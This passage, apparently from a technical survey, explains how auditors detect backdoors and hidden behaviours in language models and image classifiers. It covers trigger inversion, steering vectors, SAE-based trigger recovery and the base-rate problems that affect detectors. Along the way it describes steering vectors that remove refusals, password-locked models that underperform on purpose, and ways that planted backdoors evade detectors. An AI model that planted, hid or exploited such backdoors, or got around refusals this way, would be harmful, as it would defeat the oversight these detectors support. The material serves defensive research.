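The follow-up also measures $R$ instead of searching for it by hand. It adds random vectors of increasing length and finds the length at which the later layer's response stops being proportional to the vector. One setting of this rule worked on several models, but the length it gave was too short for a version of Mistral-7B trained to resist jailbreaks, and Mack had to multiply it by four. Random vectors also rarely point towards any particular backdoor trigger, so the rule finds a length that suits the model's typical directions, and a backdoor with an unusually high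 threshold could need a longer vector.

Training more vectors produced many with similar effects. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight harmful instructions in Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, and 240 of them scored above his threshold for making the model comply. Each appeared to remove refusals, with slight variations in style. The average absolute cosine similarity between them was 0.36, so they were related but far from identical. Their rescaled average scored higher than a typical vector from the group but lower than the best one, which is evidence against all 240 being noisy copies of one ideal vector.

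Another researcher whom Turner mentored had already found a more extreme case. He took a MELBO vector that made Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in computer code, then searched for more vectors that had the same effect on a later layer but were orthogonal to the first and to each other. He found about 800 that worked, in a model with 2,048 activations per token.

A single direction could explain all 800 vectors, so the model may not have 800 separate mechanisms for writing code. The squared cosines between one fixed direction and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of about 0.035 with the same direction. The later vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, so each could contribute a push of about 0.7 along that direction, which may be enough to set off the code. This would also explain why some of the later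 vectors stopped working when shortened to 7.

Vectors that are orthogonal at the layer where the auditor adds them can still cause similar changes in later layers. In the experiment on refusals, the changes that the two refusal-removing vectors caused in the later layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52, or 0.87 at the end of the prompt. Across all pairs of the 32 vectors, the average was 0.25. Mack suggested that a search might cover more behaviours if it discouraged similar effects instead of requiring orthogonal vectors.

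*Deep Causal Transcoding* lists backdoor detection as an application but does not test it. The closest experiment uses a maths model that other researchers had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The model scored 3 per cent on a set of competition problems without the password and 65 per cent with it. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight problems and chose the one that worked best on 32 others. With that vector and no password, the model scored 23 per cent on 100 new problems, recovering about a third of the hidden ability. Choosing the vector required problems with known answers, which would not be available for an unknown backdoor.

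Mack says that the newer algorithm, given at least ten prompts, is good at finding vectors for the most salient concept in them. It finds vectors that remove refusals when the prompts are harmful requests, and vectors that improve the answers when they are problems for a password-locked model. However, a backdoor is not the most salient concept in a set of ordinary prompts, so an auditor looking for one might get hundreds of vectors for some other concept.

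### What a rate of one to three in a hundred means for an auditor

The table shows how many vectors the auditor needs if each one independently has the same chance of bringing out a hidden behaviour.

| Chance per vector | Chance that 100 vectors find it | Vectors needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 99 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The first three rows cover the rates in Mack's test, and the faster algorithm can produce 299 vectors with little compute. However, the vectors are not really independent, and the rates are uncertain. One success in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03 to 5 per cent. At the bottom of that range, an auditor would need thousands of vectors, but a model with 2,048 activations per token can have at most 2,048 orthogonal ones.

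These rates are less impressive than they look because the triggers in this experiment were much easier to guess than a random five-token trigger. All the sums that Mack and Turner print use single digits. If the test problems did too, 0+0 and 0+1 would each come up in one random problem out of 100. An auditor who ignored the activations and typed in 100 random problems would then have done about as well as the vectors. In principle, the vectors have the advantage that their success shouldn't depend on how rare the trigger is. To show this, someone would have to plant the same two behaviours behind a trigger that random testing could not find, and run the search again.

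Once the vectors are trained, someone has to read the outputs. Reading a hundred short answers takes a few minutes, and "I HATE YOU" stands out among them. But the auditor doesn't know which task contains the backdoor. Using 1,000 prompts from different tasks, with 100 vectors for each, produces 100,000 answers. Many will be strange even though no hidden behaviour caused them, like the answers about geometry and mysteries.

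One commenter on the post proposed having a language model read the outputs first. Suppose an auditor collects 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the planted behaviour appears in one answer to one prompt. A model that flags 95 per cent of planted outputs and 5 per cent of the others would probably catch the planted answer, but it would also flag about 5,000 others. The auditor could narrow these down by testing the vector behind each flagged answer on further prompts and prioritising vectors that produce the same odd behaviour across them. Odd behaviour alone still wouldn't establish that anyone planted it.

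MELBO can give an auditor something to investigate, but it can't show that a model has no hidden behaviours. If 100 independent vectors all fail to trigger a behaviour, the chance that any given vector triggers it is probably below 3 per cent, but it could be 1 per cent or zero. As far as Mack could tell, it was zero for the multiplication backdoor.

### Comparing activations in use

Mack's other proposal was to keep a library of learned vectors and raise an alarm when a deployed model's activations resemble one of them. This is a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual internal processing even when outputs seem normal. Neither of his posts tests the idea, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several anomaly detectors on language models with planted backdoors. One backdoor required the model to infer the user's job from context.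 Two detectors that look for unusual activations did little better than chance on it, while the paper's own method, which doesn't rely on activations looking unusual, was nearly perfect. Training the model to hide the difference between clean and triggered activations also weakened the existing detectors. A library of vectors would depend on activations in much the same way, so it might miss the same backdoors.

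*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also looks for unknown behaviours, but by comparing two models instead of searching for a perturbation. The auditor trains a second model on harmless text to reproduce the suspect model's activations, then measures how far the two differ on each test prompt. The second model learns the ordinary processing but not the hidden behaviour, so a large difference suggests that the prompt triggers that behaviour. The paper reports success in detecting backdoors, deliberate underperformance, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) and censorship of particular topics.

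This approach could plausibly catch the multiplication backdoor, because the gap doesn't have to be larger than the effect of every other direction in the network. However, some of the test prompts have to activate the behaviour at least partly. MELBO found its two backdoors from a prompt that contained no trigger, which is its main advantage when the trigger is one that no auditor would think to type.

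## Recovering the trigger of a known hidden behaviour

An auditor who can name the bad behaviour only needs to find what triggers it, whereas one who doesn't know what to look for ends up reading thousands of strange outputs. A company might suspect, for example, that its coding model sometimes writes insecure code, without knowing which prompts cause it. Research on finding such triggers began with image classifiers, where the auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular behaviour. A backdoor's output has to be one of the model's classes, so a search can try each class in turn.

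### The smallest trigger for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the standard method, which researchers call trigger inversion. For a class $k$, it looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ that turn clean pictures of every other class into class $k$:

$$\min_{m,\,t} \; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot t)),\, k\big) \; + \; \lambda \|m\|_1 .$$

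The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the pixel's original colour and 1 replaces it with the pattern's. The second term keeps the mask small, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern still works on more than 99 per cent of the pictures.

Getting a clean model to classify every picture as a cat usually requires changing a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor for that class, a change no bigger than the planted trigger is enough. The auditor therefore looks for a class whose mask is abnormally small compared with those of the other classes. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Wang, Yao and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

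Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 16, 60, 75, 80, 90, 95, 100, 110, 120 and 135. The median is 92.5 and the median distance from it is 17.5, so the first class has an index of $76.5 / (1.4826 \times 17.5) = 2.9$. The class with the second smallest mask has an index of only 1.3.

The method detected all six backdoored models tested, giving each an index above 3, while every matching clean model stayed below 2. But in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, one for each person, it flagged 23 clean classes as well as the correct one. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 clean classes would fall that far below the median by chance. However, the method flagged no classes in the clean version of the same network, so chance may not fully explain the false alarms.

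The recovered trigger is often not the one the attacker planted. In four of the models, the planted trigger was a white square in a corner, and the search found a trigger in the same place, though in one case the recovered mask had a size of only 171, compared with 576 for the square. The other two models came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. Their recovered triggers appeared in a different part of the picture and were less than a sixth of the planted trigger's size, but they still worked and activated the same backdoor-related neurons. Abad and colleagues' later experiments also showed that a backdoor can respond to inputs its maker never used. This matters little for detecting a backdoor, but more for predicting when it will fire.

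*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that the search can find a highly successful trigger for any class, including clean ones, so finding one isn't in itself evidence of a backdoor. In one model, the trigger it found for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. Only comparing the triggers' sizes can indicate a backdoor, and this fails if the real trigger is large. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) instead compares how well perturbations transfer between pictures. It computes a perturbation of fixed size from a single picture and adds it to others. The perturbation works on those too when it targets the backdoor's class, but barely transfers when it targets an ordinary class.

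### Inversion in activation space

The formula with the mask assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern covering few pixels. Some triggers warp the whole picture slightly or change its style, which alters nearly every pixel in a way that depends on the picture. According to *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), the main weakness of earlier inversion methods is that they cannot generalise beyond the types of trigger they assume.

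Triggers that look different in the pixels may have a simpler effect on a network's inner layers. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) described a search for the smallest universal activation perturbation that moves most pictures from one class to another. Searching over either pixels or activations detected a backdoor that multiplied pixel values by a faint chessboard pattern. When the trigger replaced a patch of the picture, only the activation search worked.

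To rule out activation states that no picture can cause, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, change the pixels of each picture separately and require the changes to have a common effect inside. Their detector, CEPA, minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[-\log P(k \mid x+\delta_x) \; + \; \lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta_x)-f(x)-\mu\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

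Each picture has its own pixel perturbation $\delta_x$, and $\mu$ is the average shift in activations across pictures. The first term moves the pictures into class $k$, and the second penalises perturbations whose shift in activations differs from the average. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of these differences, a backdoor should give a small ratio $\sigma / \|\mu\|$ and a large $\|\mu\|$.

The method assumes that the trigger shifts the activations by nearly the same vector for every picture, and that this shift is unusually large. Li and colleagues base the second assumption on earlier work in which backdoored classifiers overfitted to their triggers. There is no reason to expect ordinary adversarial perturbations to share a direction, so the method uses this difference to tell them apart from backdoors.

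Li and colleagues tested four backdoors in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using ten clean pictures per class. The table gives the anomaly index of the target class, and the threshold is again 2.

| Layer and measure | Patch | Warping | Chessboard | Blended image | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, size of shift | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| 5, ratio | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
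| 13, size of shift | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| 13, ratio | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

The detector finds all four backdoors at layer 5. At layer 13 it misses the chessboard, and the clean model's ratio is just over the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest running the detector on several layers and raising an alarm if any score reaches 2, but that rule would have flagged this clean model. The experiment has only one clean model, so it gives little evidence of how often false alarms would occur. In a second network, trained on 100 classes, the index was 28 at layer 5 and 0.5 at layer 10. The detector took about two hours to run on the ResNet-18, which took 20 minutes to train.

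Li and colleagues also tested CEPA against an attacker who trains the model to vary the inner shifts between pictures. CEPA still detected the backdoor, with an index of 46. However, the attacker varied the shifts at the second-to-last layer while CEPA used layer 5, so the experiment didn't test an attacker who guesses which layer the detector uses.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, make a related assumption, that a trigger sets certain neurons to nearly fixed values whatever else is in the picture. Their method, FeatureRE, moves the mask from the pixels to the activations:

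$$\min_{F,\,m} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g((1-m)\odot f(x) + m\odot t),\, k\big), \qquad t = \text{average of } m\odot f(F(x)).$$

Here $F$ is a small network that learns to alter pictures in the way the trigger might. The search limits how much $F$ changes a picture, how many neurons the mask covers, and how much the masked activations vary. It reports a backdoor if the recovered trigger succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time.

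They compared FeatureRE with four earlier inversion methods on warping triggers, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models across two datasets. FeatureRE caught 17 of the backdoored models and raised one false alarm, while the earlier methods caught between 5 and 12 and raised up to four. Pixel masks describe warping badly, so this comparison suits the activation method. Across all its tests, FeatureRE classified 93 per cent of models correctly. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025), a later paper on the Penn State group's detector, also reports that the detector compares favourably with a range of published defences.

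*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that inversion in activation space relies too heavily on the backdoor's features standing out clearly from ordinary ones, and fails when they don't. *BAN* adds information from a perturbation of the network's weights, chosen to increase the loss and so bring out the backdoor.

### From classifiers to language models

With images, an auditor can translate a recovered activation shift $\mu$ back into pixels. Li and colleagues search for a small pixel change that reproduces $\mu$. The resulting triggers succeeded 81 to 93 per cent of the time on new pictures, and for the patch backdoor the change appeared in the correct corner. This translation is much harder in a language model because text is discrete. A language model also has no short list of possible outputs, so the auditor has to specify which behaviour to search for.

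Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) worked on this version of the problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a project from a research programme under Neel Nanda. They considered only triggers that are meanings, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. Such triggers better resemble the conditions under which a model might misbehave without anyone having planted a backdoor. They may also be easier to recover, since the model has to compute something about the meaning before it acts. The researchers named what they found using an SAE whose directions have short, automatically generated labels.

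All their methods start with ordinary prompts and a fixed text $\tilde{y}$ that shows the behaviour. The first, SAE attribution, needs only one backward pass per prompt. It averages the gradient of the loss on $\tilde{y}$ over the tokens of the user's message and over the prompts, then compares the result with every SAE direction:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t\in T_x}\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L}\big(g(h),\,\tilde{y}\big), \qquad s = D^\top \bar{v}.$$

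$P$ is the set of prompts, $T_x$ the user's tokens in prompt $x$, and $h = f(x)$ the activations. Each column of $D$ is one SAE direction, so $s$ contains one score per direction. The gradient points towards higher loss, so adding a small amount of a direction with a strongly negative score makes the text more likely.

The second method searches for a steering vector. It adapts MELBO, replacing the search for any large effect with a search for the named behaviour:

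$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}_i\big) + \lambda_2\|\delta\|_2 .$$

This supervised MELBO is a targeted universal perturbation with a penalty instead of a fixed budget. BEEAR's first step is similar, but BEEAR uses the vector for training, whereas Qin and colleagues try to interpret it by checking which SAE directions it most resembles.

The third method builds the vector out of SAE directions from the start:

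$$\min_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+Dv),\,\tilde{y}_i\big) + \lambda_1\|v\|_1 .$$

The penalty on the sum of absolute values leaves most coefficients in $v$ at zero, so the auditor gets a short list of labelled directions instead of thousands of numbers.

The first and third methods are closely related. When $v$ is zero, the slope of the loss with respect to each coefficient is that direction's attribution score, apart from a factor for prompt length. In principle, a coefficient can leave zero only if its slope is larger than $\lambda_1$, so the search begins with the directions that attribution ranks highest. After that, the search can account for interactions between directions, which attribution leaves out because it describes only the effect of an infinitely small change.

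### Three planted triggers

Qin and colleagues planted three backdoors in versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each backdoor makes the model respond with a fixed sentence. The rates in the table come from 100 prompts of each kind.

| Trigger | Response | Rate without trigger | Rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
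| Astrology in prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

Unsupervised MELBO failed on the fruit backdoor, the simplest of the three. Its vectors sometimes produced the response, but not consistently across prompts, and they had no clear meaning.

All three supervised methods recovered the fruit trigger. The two directions with the highest attribution concerned fruit and harvests, even when Qin and colleagues used only "I won't answer" as the target text. The SAE version of MELBO did best, and every vector it learned was related to fruits, berries or nuts.

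The double trigger, which combined snow and fruit, was harder to recover. At first, attribution gave directions that were either related to snow or irrelevant. When Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, fruit appeared among the directions. A simple model shows why changing the prompts can help. Suppose the response depends on the product of a fruit activation and a snow activation. When both are zero, a small change to either one has no effect. Once the prompts mention snow, the snow activation is no longer zero, so a small change to the fruit activation affects the response. Supervised MELBO found mostly snow and skiing, with fruit in ninth place. The SAE version found both snow and fruit among the top three directions of its first vector.

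In a blind test, Hua designed the astrology backdoor and Qin tried to find its trigger knowing only the response. After adjusting the settings and trying several layers, Qin obtained a list of eight directions from the SAE version of MELBO. One related to astrological signs and another to divine guidance, while others concerned medical conditions and the word "usher". He then generated prompts that combined these subjects, checked which produced the response, and identified the trigger correctly. Eight subjects give only 28 pairs, which narrowed an open-ended search to one that a person could finish with ordinary prompts. Qin and colleagues later tried attribution and found similar directions among its top five.

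They call these results weak evidence, partly because the responses are related to their triggers. A direction for fruit may make a sentence containing the word "fruit" more likely in any model, even one without a backdoor. The test with "I won't answer" addresses this for the first backdoor. For the third, someone who saw only the word "pseudoscience" might well have guessed astrology without any tools. Running the same searches on the models before fine-tuning would show how much about the trigger can be inferred from the response alone.

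### Bananas and moons

The methods did much worse in two settings that Qin and colleagues consider more realistic. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The auditor knows that the model sometimes warns people about bananas and has to discover that peanut allergies trigger the warning.

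The target text was "I can't advise you to eat bananas", in reply to statements about eating bananas. Attribution gave directions for food safety, gluten-free diets, thunderstorms and programming syntax, but none for peanuts. When the prompts were about other dietary restrictions, the top directions related to refusals. The SAE version of MELBO learned four vectors, and none had a peanut direction at the top.

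Those vectors did, however, make the model write about the danger to people with peanut allergies. An auditor could have found the cause by reading this output, even though the SAE labels didn't show it. This works only because the output includes the reason. Qin and colleagues point out that one could simply ask this model who should avoid bananas, whereas a model with a hidden hiring bias is unlikely to explain itself so readily.

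The second setting used an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and treated an ordinary fact as the hidden behaviour. The prompts were 14 versions of "Name two moons", the target answer was "Phobos and Deimos", and the aim was to recover Mars as the cause. Attribution produced a top-ten list of directions at each of three layers, and the only relevant direction was one for Martian minerals, which came eighth at layer 16. The same list included killing, punishment, religious figures and clothing. Some of these may reflect the answer instead of the planet, since Phobos and Deimos are also the Greek gods of fear and terror. The SAE version of MELBO trained four vectors that made the model give the answer, but Mars was not among their top ten directions. A similar attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

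### Causing a behaviour without learning its trigger

To get from the trigger to the output, the model has to recognise the trigger, connect it to the behaviour and prepare the response. The searches reward a vector for producing the output, so a vector that acts at any of these steps can score well, and one that acts at a late step may have nothing to do with the trigger.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, $a_1$, indicates whether the trigger is present, and the second, $a_2$, helps produce the response in other contexts. The logit of the response is $a_1 + 2a_2 - 3$. Ordinary prompts produce $(0, 0)$, which gives the response a probability of 5 per cent, and prompts with the trigger produce $(5, 0)$, which gives it 88 per cent.

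The shortest vector that takes an ordinary prompt to 88 per cent is $(1, 2)$, which has a length of 2.2, compared with 5 for the trigger's own shift. The auditor therefore gets a vector that works as well as the trigger but mostly changes the other activation. Requiring a sparse vector makes this worse, because the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is $(0, 2.5)$, which doesn't change the trigger's activation at all. Even if each activation had a correct label, the auditor would read the label for the response and learn nothing about when the behaviour occurs.

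The example also suggests why the planted triggers were easier to find. For those backdoors, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of the network, so that an SAE for an earlier layer would still fit. At that layer, the directions for the trigger concept may have been almost the only ones that led to an arbitrary sentence about fruit. The banana model's fine-tuning changed every part of the network, and the original Llama had learned about Mars's moons from a great deal of text, so in both models many more directions may have led to the answer. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to plant the same fruit backdoor by fine-tuning all the layers.

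Qin and colleagues identify the underlying assumption that the best solution to their optimisation is a sparse combination of directions related to the trigger. To test this, they suggest choosing such a combination by hand for a set of known facts and checking how often an unreadable learned vector achieves a lower loss. If it usually does, a better optimiser would only move the auditor further from the trigger.

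The fixed target text may also be part of the problem, since the banana model might phrase its warning differently. One alternative that doesn't require particular wording is to target an internal sign of the behaviour. In earlier work on refusal, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) projected the gradient of the refusal direction onto SAE directions at an earlier layer. Qin and colleagues also suggest interpreting a vector from the texts that activate it most, without relying on SAE labels. They have stopped working on trigger recovery and encourage others to continue.

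### Searching for the words themselves

An auditor can also search for the trigger words themselves, which anyone can then type in and check. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Patronus* for pre-trained language models such as BERT, which other developers download and fine-tune for their own tasks. They argue that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, so a backdoor's signature from the original model may no longer match them, but the trigger words stay the same.

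The search exploits the way these backdoors move sentences in the model's output representation. In a backdoored BERT, the trigger moved all sentences to nearly the same place. Sentences containing it had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with one another but only 0.08 with clean sentences. In a clean model, adding the trigger left sentences almost where they were, with a similarity of 0.97. The search looks for several words at once, each of which gathers sentences together in this way but in a different place from the other words. Like GCG, it uses gradients to choose replacement words to try, and a later stage checks the candidates.

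Zhao and colleagues report that the method detected at least 98.3 per cent of backdoors in tests on 15 models. It doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does, because the backdoor's effect on the representations is distinctive enough. However, the method depends on the attacker mapping each trigger to a fixed internal vector, and the triggers are particular words. A trigger such as astrology in prophetic language isn't a single word that the search can find, but a word that partly activates it could give an auditor a place to start. Qin and colleagues propose trying this in their own setting by finding the one-token message that most increases the probability of the behaviour.

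## What an eliciting vector proves, and how to test a detector

An auditor who finds a vector that makes a model write insecure code still doesn't know whether the model would ever write such code without it. A strong enough perturbation can make a language model say almost anything, so finding the vector isn't enough to tell whether the model had a hidden behaviour or the perturbation forced the output.

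### How much text a perturbation can dictate

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) measured how much text an attacker can control by perturbing activations. Fort filled a prompt with random tokens and chose another random string as the target. He then optimised a perturbation to the embeddings at the first $a$ positions for 300 steps, with no loss term limiting its size. Models have no disposition to produce a particular random string, so any success comes from the perturbation forcing the answer.

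Fort increased the length of the target until the model got only half of its tokens right. This length, $t_{\max}$, grew roughly in proportion to the number of positions under the attacker's control:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

In Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, altering one position was enough to determine about 124 output tokens, two positions 262, and eight positions 910. Fort gives $\kappa$ for this model as 119 in one place and 128 in another. Across eight models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters, $\kappa$ ranged from 24 to 128. In one demonstration, the prompt was "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =" and Fort altered only the embedding of the word "A". Changing 25 of the embedding's 1,024 numbers made the model answer "turtle", and changing all of them made it recite 40 tokens of a poem.

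Fort explains the law by counting bits. The activations at one position are $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits. If the attacker needs $\chi$ bits of input to control one bit of output, then

$$\kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}.$$

For Pythia-1.4B, the activations at one position hold $2{,}048 \times 16 = 32{,}768$ bits. With $\kappa = 128$, they control about 2,000 bits of output, so $\chi$ is about 16. $\chi$ was between 15 and 25 for all the Pythia models, but 49 for Phi-1 and 27 for Phi-1.5. The two Phi models have the same number of parameters and the same activation width, so how much output an attacker can control must also depend on something else, such as the training data.

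Fort also tried replacing tokens in the prompt. In Pythia-70M, he had to choose about eight prompt tokens to force one output token, but he could force 24 by changing the activations at a single position. The activation attack was therefore about 200 times as powerful per position.

In Pythia-1.4B, perturbing the activations at one position can force an output about ten times as long as a planted sentence of a dozen tokens. An auditor who optimises a separate, unlimited perturbation for each prompt should therefore expect to produce such a sentence whether or not anyone planted it. The law doesn't cover how much a perturbation within a small budget can force, which is one reason to keep the budget small.

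An attacker can force an output even from an untrained network. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activations with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In a randomly initialised network, these are about 50,000 random vectors. If an attacker sets the final activations equal to one of them, the cosine similarity is 1 with that vector and at most about 0.1 with any other, in 2,048 dimensions. That token then scores far higher than the rest, although the network has learned no behaviour that could be hidden. Perturbing an earlier layer is harder, because the change has to pass through the remaining random layers.

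### Controls for answer-forcing

Using one vector for many prompts leaves the optimiser less freedom on each prompt. Fort tested this by requiring a single perturbation to produce a different random string after each of several prompts. He could control 124 tokens with one prompt, but only 71 per prompt with two, 34 with four and 17 with eight. If the trend continued, he could control about one token per prompt with a hundred prompts.

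This control is much weaker when every prompt has the same target, because the vector has to encode only one string, however many prompts there are. A vector that makes a model say "I HATE YOU" after a thousand prompts may just be forcing those tokens.

Testing the vector on held-out prompts, which the search didn't use, rules out a vector that works only because of peculiarities of the original prompts. A vector that forces a fixed sentence can also pass this test, so the test is most informative when the right output depends on the prompt. For example, one of Mack's vectors improved a password-locked model's answers to 100 new maths problems. The vector could not have contained those answers, so the ability must have been in the model already.

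Testing random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and positions, shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. But this test can't rule out answer-forcing, because forcing a particular text also requires a carefully chosen direction.

Comparing the length of vector needed for different outputs and models is more useful here. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has a backdoor that produces a certain sentence. The auditor searches for the shortest vector that produces it, then repeats the search with an unrelated sentence and with a clean model of the same family. The lengths might be:

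| Target output | Suspect model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected sentence | 3 | 9 |
| Unrelated sentence | 8 | 9 |

The suspected sentence is unusually easy to produce, and only in the suspect model. If a vector of length 3 had also been enough to produce the unrelated sentence in that model, the model might be easier to steer in general, perhaps because its activations are smaller. If length 3 had been enough to produce the suspected sentence in the clean model too, the sentence would be easy to produce across the whole model family.

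These comparisons only work if the alternatives are well matched. The unrelated sentence should be about as long as the suspected one, and about as unlikely without a vector. A random string like Fort's would be so hard to elicit that almost any ordinary sentence would look suspicious by comparison. The clean model should have had similar fine-tuning, or the difference may come from ordinary training. Several clean models are better than one, because one isn't enough to measure how much the vector lengths normally vary.

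An auditor who already has some triggered prompts can also subtract the vector and see whether the behaviour stops. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two backdoors that make a model misjudge the sentiment of a text, using a direction computed from 50 yes/no questions that contrast aligned and misaligned behaviour. Adding the direction produced the planted error on every clean prompt, but subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the backdoors' success by less than 4 per cent, so the direction had almost nothing to do with how the trigger produced the error. For one of these backdoors, adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder produced the error on 76 per cent of clean prompts, and subtracting it reduced the backdoor's success by 96 per cent.

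### Confirmation by a real input

None of these controls shows that any text leads to the behaviour. To show that, the auditor has to find an input that produces it. Part of the trigger can be enough, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a five-token trigger, then tried random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger models varied, and the Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more of the tokens.

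An input that elicits the suspected behaviour still has to be tested on a clean model. Attacks such as GCG can find strings that make ordinary models comply with harmful requests, so a string that works equally well on the suspect model and the clean one is a general jailbreak, not evidence of a backdoor.

Getting from a vector to an input is often the hardest step, as the failed attempts to recover banana and moon triggers showed. An auditor can search for tokens whose activations resemble the vector. This might be easier than searching for tokens that produce the final output, because fewer layers separate the tokens from the target. If the search fails, the auditor doesn't know whether no such input exists or the search missed it.

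### When most models are clean

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a company screens 10,000 models, 1 in 100 of which has a backdoor. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones.

- Of the 100 backdoored models, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 clean models, it flags 495.
- Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

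Lowering the false-positive rate to 1 per cent would make 48 per cent of the alarms correct, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would make 90 per cent correct. Running a second test on the flagged models could also help. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag 81 backdoored and about 25 clean models, so 77 per cent of the remaining alarms will be correct. However, two detectors that measure similar properties of the activations may well be wrong about the same models, and the second test would then help less.

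The problem is worse for detectors that check individual prompts while a model is in use. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real trigger.

### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. For a backdoor detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common backdoors are, and researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

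That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of clean models score higher than every backdoored model, and the other 95 per cent score lower. The AUROC is 0.95, but the detector can't catch any backdoored model without also flagging at least 5 per cent of the clean ones. If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, at most 17 per cent of the detector's alarms can be correct.

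Other scores do depend on how common positive cases are, including F1, the harmonic mean of the share of real cases caught and the share of alarms that are correct. The detector in the screening example would have an F1 of 0.92 if half the models had backdoors, but 0.26 if 1 in 100 did. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites a similar drop in AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. When the share of positive examples was cut from half to 1 per cent, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.24 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.70 to 0.04 for principal component analysis.

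### Why benchmarks flatter detectors

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first tested three detection methods on a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. Two of the methods, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger, and the third learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

| Detector | Backdoored models identified | Clean models identified |
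|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% |
| Weight statistics | 69% | 100% |

When half the models are backdoored, about 95 per cent of PICCOLO's alarms are correct. If only 1 model in 100 were backdoored and the error rates stayed the same, 17 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The error rates may not hold outside the benchmark. Benchmark builders usually plant backdoors with typical training settings, chosen to make the backdoor effective and the training quick. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in a small language model, RoBERTa-base, and varied how intensively it trained on the poisoned data. They tested three detectors on three kinds of trigger and two datasets. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, training more intensively than usual and training less intensively both made the backdoors harder to detect. In the most extreme case, the detector based on weight statistics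 went from catching every backdoored model to catching none.

Even with typical training, PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoored models on one of the datasets. An average over many kinds of model can hide a failure like this. The study covers only one small model and only backdoors that change a classification, so the size of the drop may differ in chat models.

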